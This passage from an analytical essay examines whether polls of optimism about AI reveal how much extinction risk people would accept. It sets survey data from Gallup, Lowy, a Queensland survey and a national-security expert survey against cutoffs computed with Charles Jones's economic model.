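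| Melbourne/KPMG: benefits outweigh risks | AI systems in use | Unstated, probably society | Mostly everyday ones | No | Size of the benefit, less everyday harms |
| Melbourne/KPMG: acceptance | AI in use in society | Unstated | Unstated | No | None |
| World Risk Poll: help or harm | Any AI of the next 20 years | People in one country | Any | No | Size of the benefit to that country |
| Lowy: benefits or risks outweigh | AI as its use spreads | Society | "Potential risks" of any kind | No | Perceived risk against cutoff, with neither stated |
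| AP-NORC: pace | AI under development in the US | Unstated | Any | Speed, by an unstated amount | The alternative of waiting |

The curvature of utility and the value of a year of life are missing from the last column because no standard question covers them. These inputs describe what a person wants rather than what they expect. In the earlier example of 10% growth, curvature alone could put the cutoff anywhere from 2% to 36%, and even a poll that measured expected benefits perfectly would not narrow that range.

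### Four respondents

A person should accept AI if the risk they perceive is below their cutoff. Four hypothetical people all expect AI to bring 10% growth. Ana and Bruno are optimists who tell Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and tell Pew that they are more excited than concerned. Carla and David are nervous and tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited.

Ana thinks the chance of extinction is 0.01%, and her cutoff is 2%, roughly what the model gives for a curvature of 3. Bruno thinks the chance is 5%, and his cutoff is 36%, which is what the model gives for log utility. Carla has the same estimate and cutoff as Ana, and she is nervous because she is a translator and expects to lose her work. David has the same estimate and cutoff as Bruno, and he is nervous because a 5% chance that everyone dies frightens him, though he thinks the gains are worth it.

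| Respondent | Mood in polls | Perceived risk | Risk cutoff | Accepts at own perceived risk | Would accept if convinced the risk is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Optimistic | 0.01% | 2% | Yes | No |
| Bruno | Optimistic | 5% | 36% | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Nervous | 0.01% | 2% | Yes | No |
| David | Nervous | 5% | 36% | Yes | Yes |

The polls group Ana with Bruno and Carla with David. Suppose a new study persuades all four that the risk is 4%. Ana and Carla turn against AI, because 4% is twice what they would accept. Bruno and David are relieved, because 4% is less than they had feared. A government that expected optimists to support AI and nervous people to oppose it would be wrong about Ana and David.

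National percentages have the same problem, because two countries with identical poll results can respond very differently to the same news about risk. Suppose 60% of people in each country accept AI because their perceived risk is below their cutoff. In the first country, everyone has a cutoff of 1%, and the 60% are those who think the risk is lower. In the second, everyone thinks the risk is 1%, and the 60% are those with higher cutoffs, mostly 10% or more. If everyone in both countries comes to believe the risk is 2%, acceptance falls to zero in the first and hardly changes in the second.

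If respondents answer by comparing the risk they perceive with the highest risk they would accept, a pollster learns only which is larger. Asking for perceived risk as well would help with Bruno, whose cutoff must be above 5% if he has weighed that chance and still favours AI. It would help much less with Ana, because her support at 0.01% shows at most that her cutoff is above 0.01%, which rules out as few cutoffs as the first yes from the woman with the hip.

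The four respondents show only that optimism about AI and willingness to accept a given risk of catastrophe don't have to go together. In real populations they still might, for instance if people who enjoy novelty are both more hopeful and more willing to gamble. Finding out would require data on both.

### Is "benefits outweigh risks" already a net judgment?

A defender of the polls can object that some optimism items measure more than mood. Someone who says that AI's benefits outweigh its risks claims to have compared the two. If the risks include extinction, then this person has already made the comparison in the economic model and found their perceived risk to be below their cutoff. On this view, a separate question about extinction would be redundant.

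The objection is a serious one for Lowy's question, which asks for a judgment "on balance" and allows any potential risk to count. In the model, a respondent who had considered everything would choose the benefits if and only if the future with AI, discounted for the chance that everyone dies, was worth more than the future without it. But we can read the answers this way only if respondents had extinction in mind, we know how likely they thought it was, and they compared AI with the right alternative.

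The evidence on the first requirement is mixed. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a poll that the research firm Public First ran in 15 countries in June 2026. Losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Public concern therefore extends beyond deepfakes and redundancies. But an AI could take control without killing everyone, and respondents who fear for their jobs may not have considered extinction at all. A yes or no answer to Lowy's question doesn't show whether a respondent considered it.

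If a respondent did consider extinction, their answer accounts for it only at the probability they had in mind. Ana could honestly tell Lowy that the benefits outweigh the risks, including extinction, because she thought the chance of extinction was 1 in 10,000. Once the new study has convinced her that the chance is 4%, she would give the opposite answer, even though her cutoff has stayed at 2%.

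The middle answers are a further problem, because in the model, people who say AI does equal amounts of harm and good are indifferent between having AI and not having it, so the risk they perceive exactly equals the cutoff. That is unlikely to be true of 52% of Americans. They more likely mean that AI does a good deal of both, or that they can't tell. If so, some of those who said AI does more good or more harm were probably also giving a general impression, not the result of a calculation about extinction.

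Lowy also doesn't specify what respondents should compare today's AI with. One Australian may compare it with a world that never develops AI, and another with the same technology under stricter laws. The second could say that the risks outweigh the benefits because better laws are achievable, and still prefer today's AI to none.

People can think AI's risks outweigh its benefits and still accept some risk of catastrophe. Carla could be one of the 64% of Australians who gave Lowy the pessimistic answer. She would be weighing lost livelihoods and fake videos against cheaper services, but she would accept a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for 10% growth with a share for translators. The net judgment reading, applied to pessimists, would wrongly count her as refusing AI's catastrophe risk. It would also let campaigners cite all 64% as opponents of taking that risk.

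If the poll included a numerical tradeoff question, the pollster would not have to guess which harm Carla was weighing or how likely she thought it was.

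## Does optimism go with risk tolerance, among people and among countries?

If optimistic people tend to have high risk cutoffs, polls of optimism could be a rough guide to how much catastrophe risk people would accept, just as weight is a rough guide to height. One reason to expect this link is that optimists expect larger benefits, which raise the cutoff in Charles Jones's model. Another is that people who like taking chances may also like new technology.

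### Risk-takers and support for AI

Since April 2024, Jason Jones (a sociologist at Stony Brook University, not the economist Charles Jones) has run an automated survey that asks 11 new American adults every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Support for AI Development* (Jason Jones, 2026) reports the answers of 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they cover most ages and both sexes but are not a perfect sample of the country. Respondents chose one of seven answers, scored from −3 to +3, and rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very willing").

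Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.203 points more support for AI (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). Between the bottom and top of the risk scale, that is a difference of two of the six steps from the lowest to the highest level of support. People who were not at all willing to take risks were close to neutral about AI on average, while those who were very willing mostly agreed that development should continue.

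The narrow interval shows that the link is real, but not that it is strong. Jones doesn't report how much of the variation in support the risk question explains, but the interval and sample size imply about 8%. The slope is about 27 times its standard error, which in a simple regression gives a share of 27² / (27² + 8,549).

An 8% share of the variance means a correlation of about 0.28. If both traits follow bell curves, about 59% of people with above-average willingness to take risks also support AI more than average. Guessing a person's attitude to risk from their support for AI would therefore be only a little more accurate than flipping a coin.

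Guessing the person's risk cutoff would be harder still, because the question about risk measures it only indirectly. The question is about general habits, and someone may drive fast and invest boldly but refuse to gamble with everyone else's life. Suppose, for illustration, that general willingness to take risks has a correlation of 0.3 with the cutoff for extinction, and that support for AI is related to the cutoff only through this willingness. The correlation between support and the cutoff would then be 0.28 × 0.3, or about 0.08, and support would explain less than 1% of the variation in cutoffs. Even with a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.3, support would explain only about 3%.

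Why risk-takers support AI is also unclear. Jason Jones suggests that Americans see AI as risky, so those who mind risk least support it most. But risk-takers may see less danger in AI, and the survey did not measure how dangerous respondents thought it was. A difference between the sexes could also explain part of the link. Men's support averaged 1.34 and women's 0.67, and in most surveys men say they are more willing to take risks.

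However, the link may be weak partly because most respondents saw little danger. Ana, the optimist who put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, would support AI whether her cutoff was 2% or 36%. Differences in cutoffs affect who supports AI only when the perceived risk is high enough to exceed some of them. Jones predicts that willingness to take risks will explain more of the support for AI over the next year, based on the intuition that people increasingly see AI as dangerous. So far, there is only weak evidence that the link is growing.

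Support averaged 0.99 over the first 30 days of the survey and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones estimates that it rose until about April 2025 and then fell by almost one point a year. People's general attitudes to risk usually change slowly, so Americans probably changed their minds about AI rather than about how much risk they would accept. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with catastrophe. Among respondents who explained their answers, the odds of mentioning water or electricity rose more than sixfold with each year of the survey. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

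### How one feeling can shape two judgments

Optimists may accept AI because they think it is safe rather than because they tolerate more danger. A German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), gives this some support. It used 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each of 1,100 participants rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and how positive or negative the prospect seemed overall.

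Across the 71 statements, average perceived risk and average perceived benefit had a correlation of −0.52, so Germans as a whole tended to see less benefit in the prospects they saw as riskier. This correlation compares topics, and it could partly reflect which topics the researchers chose. The correlation that matters for optimists compares people, using each participant's average ratings of the statements they saw. It was stronger, at −0.64, so participants who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit.

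Perceived benefit predicted overall value better than perceived risk did. Across topics, the correlation with value was 0.90 for benefit and −0.80 for risk, and benefit also had the larger weight when the researchers used both to predict value (0.67 against −0.49). Benefit was also the stronger predictor across people. If Germans weigh benefit and risk the same way when asked whether AI is good or bad, their answers reflect the gains they hope for more than the dangers they fear.

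Psychologists explain the negative correlation by what they call the affect heuristic. On this account, people who like a technology infer from that feeling that it is useful and safe, while people who dislike it infer that it is neither. In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994), Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people's judgments of a technology's risk and benefit were both related to how favourably they felt about it in general.

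Melissa Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested the idea with experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). When participants had to answer under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, the negative relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In another experiment, participants received information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Those told that the benefits of nuclear power were high, for example, tended to judge its risk to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risk. If people judge AI in the same way, news of a cancer drug designed by AI could lower their estimate of the chance of extinction.

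Suppose two people both have a γ of 3, so that extra income soon stops improving their lives. One loves AI, expects it to bring 20% growth and puts the chance of extinction at 0.01%. The other dislikes AI, expects 10% growth and puts the chance at 5%. By the earlier formula, their cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk are 2.2% and 1.9%. The first person supports AI and the second opposes it, almost entirely because they disagree about how dangerous it is. If they agreed on the probability of extinction, they would make the same choice unless that probability fell between 1.9% and 2.2%.

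The German correlations are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Brauner and colleagues describe the pattern as a cognitive bias, but a person can have good reasons to expect both high benefits and low risks. For instance, someone who trusts the government to regulate AI well should expect both. A correlation of −0.64 also means perceived benefit explains only about 41% of the variation in perceived risk between people.

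People also often have mixed feelings about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68% of respondents in the 47-country Melbourne and KPMG study were optimistic and 61% were worried. At least 29% must therefore have been both.

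Gallup's researchers found the same ambivalence when they tested a question on whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. They interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and many refused to choose. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe a South African business owner who was proud of ChatGPT, his "15th employee", but uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". A single optimism score would have hidden either his pride or his fear. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling.

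The risk ratings in the German study are not probabilities either. On a scale from −100 to +100, participants gave "AI destroys humanity" an average of 42, the same as AI deciding who gets an important loan, and gave AI administering justice 65. Many thought the end of humanity unlikely, and may have lowered their rating for that reason. A rating that combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be can't be used as a perceived risk in the economic model.

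The German team measured willingness to take risks and expected it to shape people's views of AI, but the paper reports no result for it. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the more optimistic participants were also more willing to take risks.

In a follow-up study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave the 71 statements to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged its overall value. That lower weight is closer to a high cutoff than optimism is, because it concerns what people care about and not just what they expect. But people who had always minded risk less may have been more likely to choose a career in AI, and within either group, optimists may not give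 risk less weight than pessimists do. The weights also apply to the same rating scale, on which the end of humanity scored no higher than a loan decision.

### Worried countries and worried people

Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret, as Gallup's September 2026 poll of 37 countries shows. Negative feelings about AI were more common than positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). Positive feelings were most widespread in China (90%), Singapore (89%) and Kenya (87%) (Begeek, *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, 2026). But Diego-Rosell, who wrote Gallup's report on the poll, also notes high levels of worry in Western countries.

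These percentages describe only people who have heard of AI tools, because Gallup asks only them about their feelings. Antipov (2026) reports in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* that 96% of adults in Singapore had heard of them, compared with 12% in Malawi. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, so its figures on Malawians' feelings come from roughly 120 people, who are probably richer and better educated than other Malawians.

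Worry was highest in the United States (74%), followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). On average, 29% of people in these seven rich countries use AI every day, compared with 17% in the other thirty countries. Gallup calls this combination of high worry and high use the "Paradox of the Worried West".

Antipov's figures show that within the United States and Canada, the people who use AI every day are the least worried. So the averages above don't show that using AI makes people worry.

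| Country | Daily users who worry | Less frequent users who worry | People who have never used AI and worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Both patterns can hold because something other than use makes Americans and Canadians worry more than people elsewhere, whether or not they use AI. It could be news about layoffs, warnings from AI companies' staff or a gloomier national mood. Diego-Rosell told Gault that stress elsewhere in people's lives may affect their reactions to AI, and that the data can't separate that stress from those reactions. The data also can't show whether using AI calms people or calmer people use it more.

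Inferring how two traits are related among people from how they are related among countries is called the ecological fallacy. For example, a hypothetical rich country might have 30% optimists, with an average risk cutoff of 2%, and 70% pessimists, with an average cutoff of 4%. A poorer country might have 70% optimists, with an average cutoff of 8%, and 30% pessimists, with an average cutoff of 10%. The national averages would be 3.4% and 8.6%, so the more optimistic country would accept more than twice as much risk, even though optimists in both countries would accept less than pessimists.

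This could happen if the optimists in each country were the people with good incomes and interesting jobs, who enjoy using AI and also have more to lose. A government that inferred from the national averages that its optimistic citizens were more willing than others to take the risk would be wrong, because they would be less willing.

Differences among people within one country also don't establish why countries differ. Even if risk-takers in the United States are more supportive of AI, it doesn't follow that China is more positive because Chinese people are more willing to take risks. The American survey compared Americans with one another, so it couldn't measure the effect of national conditions that were the same for all of them.

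### Why cutoffs might differ between countries

Economic theory gives a reason to expect higher cutoffs in poorer countries, based on income rather than optimism. Extra consumption improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's, so an AI that made both richer would justify a larger risk for the poor person.

In the earlier example with γ = 2, a year of life at the average American's consumption of $40,000 has a value of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Halving consumption doubles the distance to that ceiling, so a year at $20,000 has a value of 5 and a year at $10,000 has a value of 3. More money can therefore add little to the value of the American's year, but it could more than double the value of a year for the person on $10,000.

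A year of life is also worth less to poorer people when measured in their own consumption, because a dollar matters more to them. At γ = 2, it is worth 6 years' consumption to the average American and 2.5 to someone on $20,000. The table gives the cutoffs for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year for everyone. The cutoffs are new calculations using Charles Jones's formula, and they assume that people everywhere have the same preferences and differ only in income.

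| Consumption a year | Value of a year of life, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Value of a year of life, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 6.0 | 36% | 6.0 | 4.9% |
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 39% | 2.5 | 10% |
| $10,000 | 4.6 | 42% | 0.75 | 21% |
| $4,000 | 3.7 | 46% | Below zero | 63% |

At γ = 2, the population on $10,000 should accept about four times as much risk as the Americans, even if both expect the same growth from AI and feel the same about it. Under log utility (γ = 1), the cutoff rises by only about 5 percentage points.

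The last row is a reason not to take the larger differences literally. At γ = 2, the model gives a negative value to any year lived on less than about $5,700. The cutoff of 63% exists only because growth in the model later lifts these people above that level. It is hard to believe that a large part of humanity is living through years worse than death, and that only future growth makes their lives worth continuing. So either γ = 2 is too high for comparisons across such a wide range of incomes, or people in poor countries value their lives in a way that the American figures don't reflect.

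The dollar values suggest a similar problem. With γ = 2, doubling consumption from $20,000 to $40,000 raises the value of a year of life from $50,000 to $240,000, almost fivefold. Under log utility it rises from about $106,000 to $240,000, a little more than twofold. Economists disagree about how fast the value of life rises with income, but most estimates are well below a fivefold rise when income doubles. If the value of a year of life rises in proportion to income, people everywhere value it at six years' consumption, and the formula gives a poor country the same cutoff as a rich one.

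A higher cutoff in poorer countries is therefore a prediction, and its size depends on inputs that researchers have measured mostly in rich countries. The figures in the table don't come from asking people in poor countries what risk they would accept. Those people might refuse the risk for reasons the model omits, such as religious belief, a duty to their descendants or anger at foreign companies for risking their lives.

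#### The share of the gains

The prediction also assumes that poorer countries get their full share of the growth. If the population on $20,000 expects only 4% growth from AI because most of the profits go abroad, its cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 10% to 5.3%, close to that of Americans who expect 10% growth. If it expects only 3%, the cutoff falls to 3.2%, lower than the Americans'. If AI would leave a country's growth at 2% and bring no other benefit, its people have no reason to accept any risk.

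Many people expect AI to help them personally more than it helps their country. Chalfant reports that, among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 of Gallup's 37 countries thought it would improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected a positive effect on their country. So in at least seven countries, most of these adults were hopeful for themselves, but no more than half were hopeful for their country. Gallup's questions don't measure how large a gain people expect, so the answers can't replace the growth rates in the calculation.

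#### Life expectancy

If AI improved medicine, people with shorter lives would have more to gain from it. In the model, life expectancy is 100 years in a country with a death rate of 1% a year and 67 years in one with a rate of 1.5%. If AI halves the death rate in both countries without changing growth, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 26% in the longer-lived country and 31% in the shorter-lived one. If AI brings only faster growth, the cutoffs are 4.9% and 5.2%, so life expectancy hardly matters unless people expect medical gains.

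Age complicates the comparison, because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. Poorer countries often have lower life expectancy but younger populations. A 20-year-old in Nigeria can expect more remaining years than a 60-year-old in Japan, even though life expectancy at birth is much higher in Japan. The young Nigerian would lose more years in an extinction and needs a medical breakthrough less urgently. A Japanese pensioner with heart disease may therefore have the higher cutoff.

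#### Attitudes to risk

Countries may also differ in how much their people like to take risks. The best data come from the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk, Anke Becker and colleagues describe in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). It covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, much as in Jason Jones's survey, and then made five choices between a sure sum of money and a coin toss for a larger one. After each choice, the interviewer raised or lowered the sure sum to find the amount at which the respondent would switch from one option to the other.

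People in Africa and the Middle East tended to be more willing to take risks than Western Europeans. But differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation, and the rest was between people in the same country. If people's cutoffs for extinction risk vary in a similar way, a country's average would be a poor guide to the cutoff of any one person there. Views of AI may follow the same pattern. Brauner and colleagues cite a large cross-cultural study by Wang (2025), which found that individual differences shaped people's perceptions of AI more than culture did.

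The coin tosses were for sums that a household could do without. Someone who prefers the toss to the sure sum has a lower γ for small stakes, and in the economic model a lower γ means a higher cutoff. The Global Preference Survey has no data on whether the same person would be as willing to risk everyone's life.

#### Income or optimism

Optimism about AI is more common in emerging economies, so more optimistic countries could have higher cutoffs even if optimism didn't affect the cutoffs. Lower incomes might raise the cutoffs, while young populations and recent memories of fast growth make people hopeful. National optimism would then predict cutoffs fairly well as long as poorer countries stayed more hopeful, but it would fail to do so in rich, optimistic countries or poor, pessimistic ones.

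Singapore is one such place. It is about as rich as the United States, but the share of its people with positive feelings about AI is almost as high as in China. According to Begeek, 77% of Singaporeans who have heard of AI expect it to help their country, compared with 36% in the United States. If income matters most, Singaporeans' cutoffs should be close to Americans'. If optimism predicts cutoffs by itself, they should be closer to those of Kenyans, who feel much the same about AI but are far poorer.

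## Surveys that set a risk against a benefit

A pollster would have to ask people in Singapore, the United States and Kenya to choose between a stated risk and a stated benefit to find out whether Singaporeans' cutoffs are closer to Americans' or to Kenyans'. Such questions are rare. The clearest examples come from Australia, which is near the bottom of the optimism rankings.

### Numerical choices in Australia

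In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians about several numerical tradeoffs in their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

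Noetel's article paraphrases the questions, so anyone relying on a single percentage should check the wording in the survey's technical report. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates that report to 26 November 2025.

The 1% item comes closest to measuring a risk cutoff, because it offers a definite benefit and the alternative is to go without it. If half of Australians refuse a 1% risk, the median cutoff for this benefit is about 1% or a little lower. The sampling error on the share who refuse is about three percentage points either way. But the result shows only how many people refuse at 1%. Those who refused might have accepted 0.9% or no risk at all, and the rest might have stopped at 2% or accepted 30%.

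Charles Jones's model gives a much higher cutoff. With the inputs used earlier, 20 more years of life raise life expectancy from 100 years to 120, so the death rate falls from 1% a year to 0.83%. At γ = 3, this raises the value of the future from 316.7 to 346.0 years of consumption, and the cutoff is 1 − 316.7/346.0, or about 8.5%. It is 8.6% at γ = 2 and 9.5% under log utility. These figures count only the extra years of life, not the benefit of solving climate change.

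The model's simple treatment of death doesn't explain the difference. A 45-year-old who expects exactly 40 more years, would get 60 with AI, and values each year 1% less than the one before should still accept a risk of about 27%. Dislike of financial risk, measured by γ, doesn't explain it either, because γ hardly affects the answer when the benefit is longer life. Extreme impatience could, but a person in Jones's model would refuse a 1% risk only if they valued each year about 16% less than the one before, and few people who pay into a pension are that impatient.

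### Why so many refused a 1% risk

One possible reason is that people were thinking of more than their own lives. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 generations, and ordinary medicine would find a way to add the same 20 years within four generations. AI would then give four generations about a quarter more life each, or one extra generation in total. A 1% risk of extinction would mean losing ten generations on average. Someone who gave every generation equal weight would accept a risk of at most 0.1% for the extra years.

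Distrust has more direct support in the survey. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. A person with a cutoff of 8.5% should refuse a stated risk of 1% if they suspect the real risk is ten times as high. They should also refuse if they believe the stated risk but see only a one-in-ten chance of getting the promised benefits, because that lowers their cutoff to about 0.9%. In both cases, the refusal would partly reflect their beliefs about AI companies, and they would accept a higher risk for a benefit they could count on than their answer suggests.

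Other respondents may have rejected the premise. Someone who thinks governments could solve climate change with wind farms and carbon taxes has no reason to take a risk for it. Someone who believes that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life may refuse at any probability, so recording their cutoff as "just under 1%" would be misleading. And some may have reacted to the word "catastrophe" and paid little attention to the number, since people handle small probabilities badly.

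It is also unclear how bad a catastrophe respondents had in mind. Noetel mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes, which could kill millions and still leave most of humanity alive. Noetel is also the corresponding author of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts that counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold, since it did more than $100 billion of damage.

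The refusals are harder to explain by self-interest if respondents had a smaller catastrophe in mind. If the catastrophe killed a million people at random, a 1% chance of it would give each person about a 1 in 820,000 chance of dying, which is a tiny risk to take for 20 more years of life. The argument about later generations would also be weaker, because they would still be born. So either respondents were thinking of something close to extinction, or they were applying a much stricter standard than the one in the economic model.

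Distrust was common, so it is probably part of the explanation, but the published percentages don't show whether the people who distrusted the companies also refused. The 1% median is therefore better read as the share of Australians who would reject such an offer in practice than as a measure of how they value survival against a longer life.

The refusals should also be interpreted in light of Australians' general pessimism about AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, only 30% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. If most of the people who did not refuse the 1% risk would accept it, some Australians who don't see a net benefit in AI would still take a chance of catastrophe for a large enough gain. That is possible because respondents to the SARA question are promised the gain, whereas people judging real AI may doubt they will ever see it. This comparison is only suggestive because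 it uses two different samples and some of those who did not refuse may have been undecided.

Australians have since become more pessimistic about AI. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that the share who told the Lowy Institute that the risks outweigh the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 65% in November 2026. It is unknown whether the share who would refuse a 1% risk also rose.

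### What support for a delay implies

The answer from the 80% who would wait ten years is weaker evidence of the highest risk people would accept than the answer from the half who refused a 1% risk, even though waiting looks more cautious. This is because both options in the question about waiting included AI.

The table uses the earlier formula to compare four options, with values in years of today's consumption. The calculation assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings no medical gains, that a catastrophe means extinction, and that growth stays at 2% during a delay. It also assumes that the 50-year delay cuts the risk to 0.5%, as the ten-year delay does.

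| Option | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now at 5% risk | 522.5 | 324.6 | 306.6 |
| Wait 10 years, then launch at 0.5% risk | 511.5 | 334.8 | 318.7 |
| Wait 50 years, then launch at 0.5% risk | 422.5 | 326.6 | 316.4 |
| Never launch | 350.0 | 325.0 | 316.7 |

Someone with log utility should launch now, because they would lose slightly more from ten years without fast growth than from the extra risk. Someone with a γ of 2 or 3 should wait. The answer changes at a γ of about 1.2, where the cutoff, meaning the highest risk a person would accept rather than never have AI, is about 20%. The 80% who support the delay could therefore have cutoffs anywhere from zero to about 20%, and many of them could prefer launching AI even at today's 5% risk to never having it.

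Support for the 50-year delay is more informative, because in this model the delay beats launching now only if γ is above about 1.9, which implies a cutoff below about 6%. At γ = 3, waiting 50 years is slightly worse than never launching. By then, ordinary growth would have made people so much richer that AI's extra income would no longer justify a 0.5% risk.

These results change if people expect AI to improve medicine. If AI also halves the death rate, launching now is slightly better than waiting ten years even at γ = 3 (409 against 407), because AI could have saved some of the people who would die during the delay. Most Australians may therefore expect much less than that from medical AI, or they may care about more than their own prospects. Support for the 50-year delay suggests the second explanation, since most people over 45 would not live to see its end.

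To favor a delay, a respondent also has to believe that it would reduce the risk. SARA's question states that the risk would fall to 0.5%. This makes the answer easier to interpret, but the 80% then includes people who would oppose a real delay because they expect companies to waste it or other countries to ignore it.

### The aviation standard

SARA's most widely quoted result is that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. Only half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is 300,000 times higher. Almost all of them should have refused if the aviation figure were their cutoff. If the other half accepted, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would take a 1% risk for a large enough benefit.

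The two answers are compatible because the aviation question offers no benefit in return for a lower safety standard. A person can reasonably want AI to be as safe as a passenger jet and still take a much larger risk if the only alternative is to lose 20 years of life. The 94% figure shows what Australians think developers should achieve, but it is poor evidence of what they would do if the developers failed.

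Noetel also calculates from expert forecasts that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so the comparison implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. This average spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster over many years. It is useful for comparing expected deaths but hides the difference between a steady loss of life and everyone dying at once, which many people consider worse.

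Noetel concludes from these results that even the lowest expert estimate of catastrophic risk, 2%, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The 1% item supports this for about half of the public and for one benefit. Some of the other half may also accept 2%.

### Experts whose perceived risk exceeds their cutoff

Unlike SARA, a survey of American national security experts compared the risk each person perceived with the risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

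Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, write in their foreword to the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), that they wanted to find a "Compton Constant" for AI. In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge how likely an atomic explosion was to set the air alight and kill everything on Earth, and whether the bomb project should go ahead despite that risk. Shanahan and Reiner wanted to know how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits, as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is.

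*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, at or above their own threshold for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Forty percent thought there was at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

If both results concern the same event, at least 21% of the experts must have given it a probability below 5% that was still at or above their threshold, so their thresholds must also have been below 5%.

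These experts expected a lot from AI. The median respondent's best guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work, would arrive by 2032. Large majorities named cybersecurity and intelligence analysis among the areas where AI held most promise. Yet most of them thought the risk had reached or passed their limit, so people can have high hopes for a technology and still judge it too risky.

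The 61% is an imperfect measure of refusal. It includes people whose perceived risk exactly equals their threshold, and experts who answer in round numbers such as 1% or 5% could easily give the same figure twice. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 111 respondents would have a margin of error of about nine points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of AI, supported the survey.

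National leadership is also an unusual benefit to weigh against a catastrophe. An expert who thinks China would build the same systems anyway may think giving up the lead would add little safety, and so might tolerate a higher risk. Another might think that an American slowdown would lead China to slow down too. The two experts' risk thresholds could differ even if they valued human life and economic growth in the same way.

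Fear of dying personally cannot explain these thresholds either. A 5% chance of a disaster that killed 10 million people at random would give each person on Earth about a 1 in 16,000 chance of dying in it, roughly half an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. Unless the experts imagined a disaster far larger than the survey's minimum, they were probably judging the risk as people responsible for a country would, counting war or the collapse of governments as well as the deaths.

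### Slowing down or building more powerful models

Most surveys that make people choose between the risks and benefits of AI give no probabilities. In September 2026, the research firm Public First ran a poll for the news organisation POLITICO in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, between 45% and 51% of respondents, depending on the country, said that AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks. Between 31% and 40% preferred to build more powerful models for the benefits they could bring humanity.

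Public First also asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. In each country, 55% to 65% of respondents called the risk moderate, significant or almost certain, while 22% to 33% called it very low or nonexistent. The question is explicitly about the end of humanity, so it avoids the confusion with job losses and deepfakes that affects most questions about optimism.

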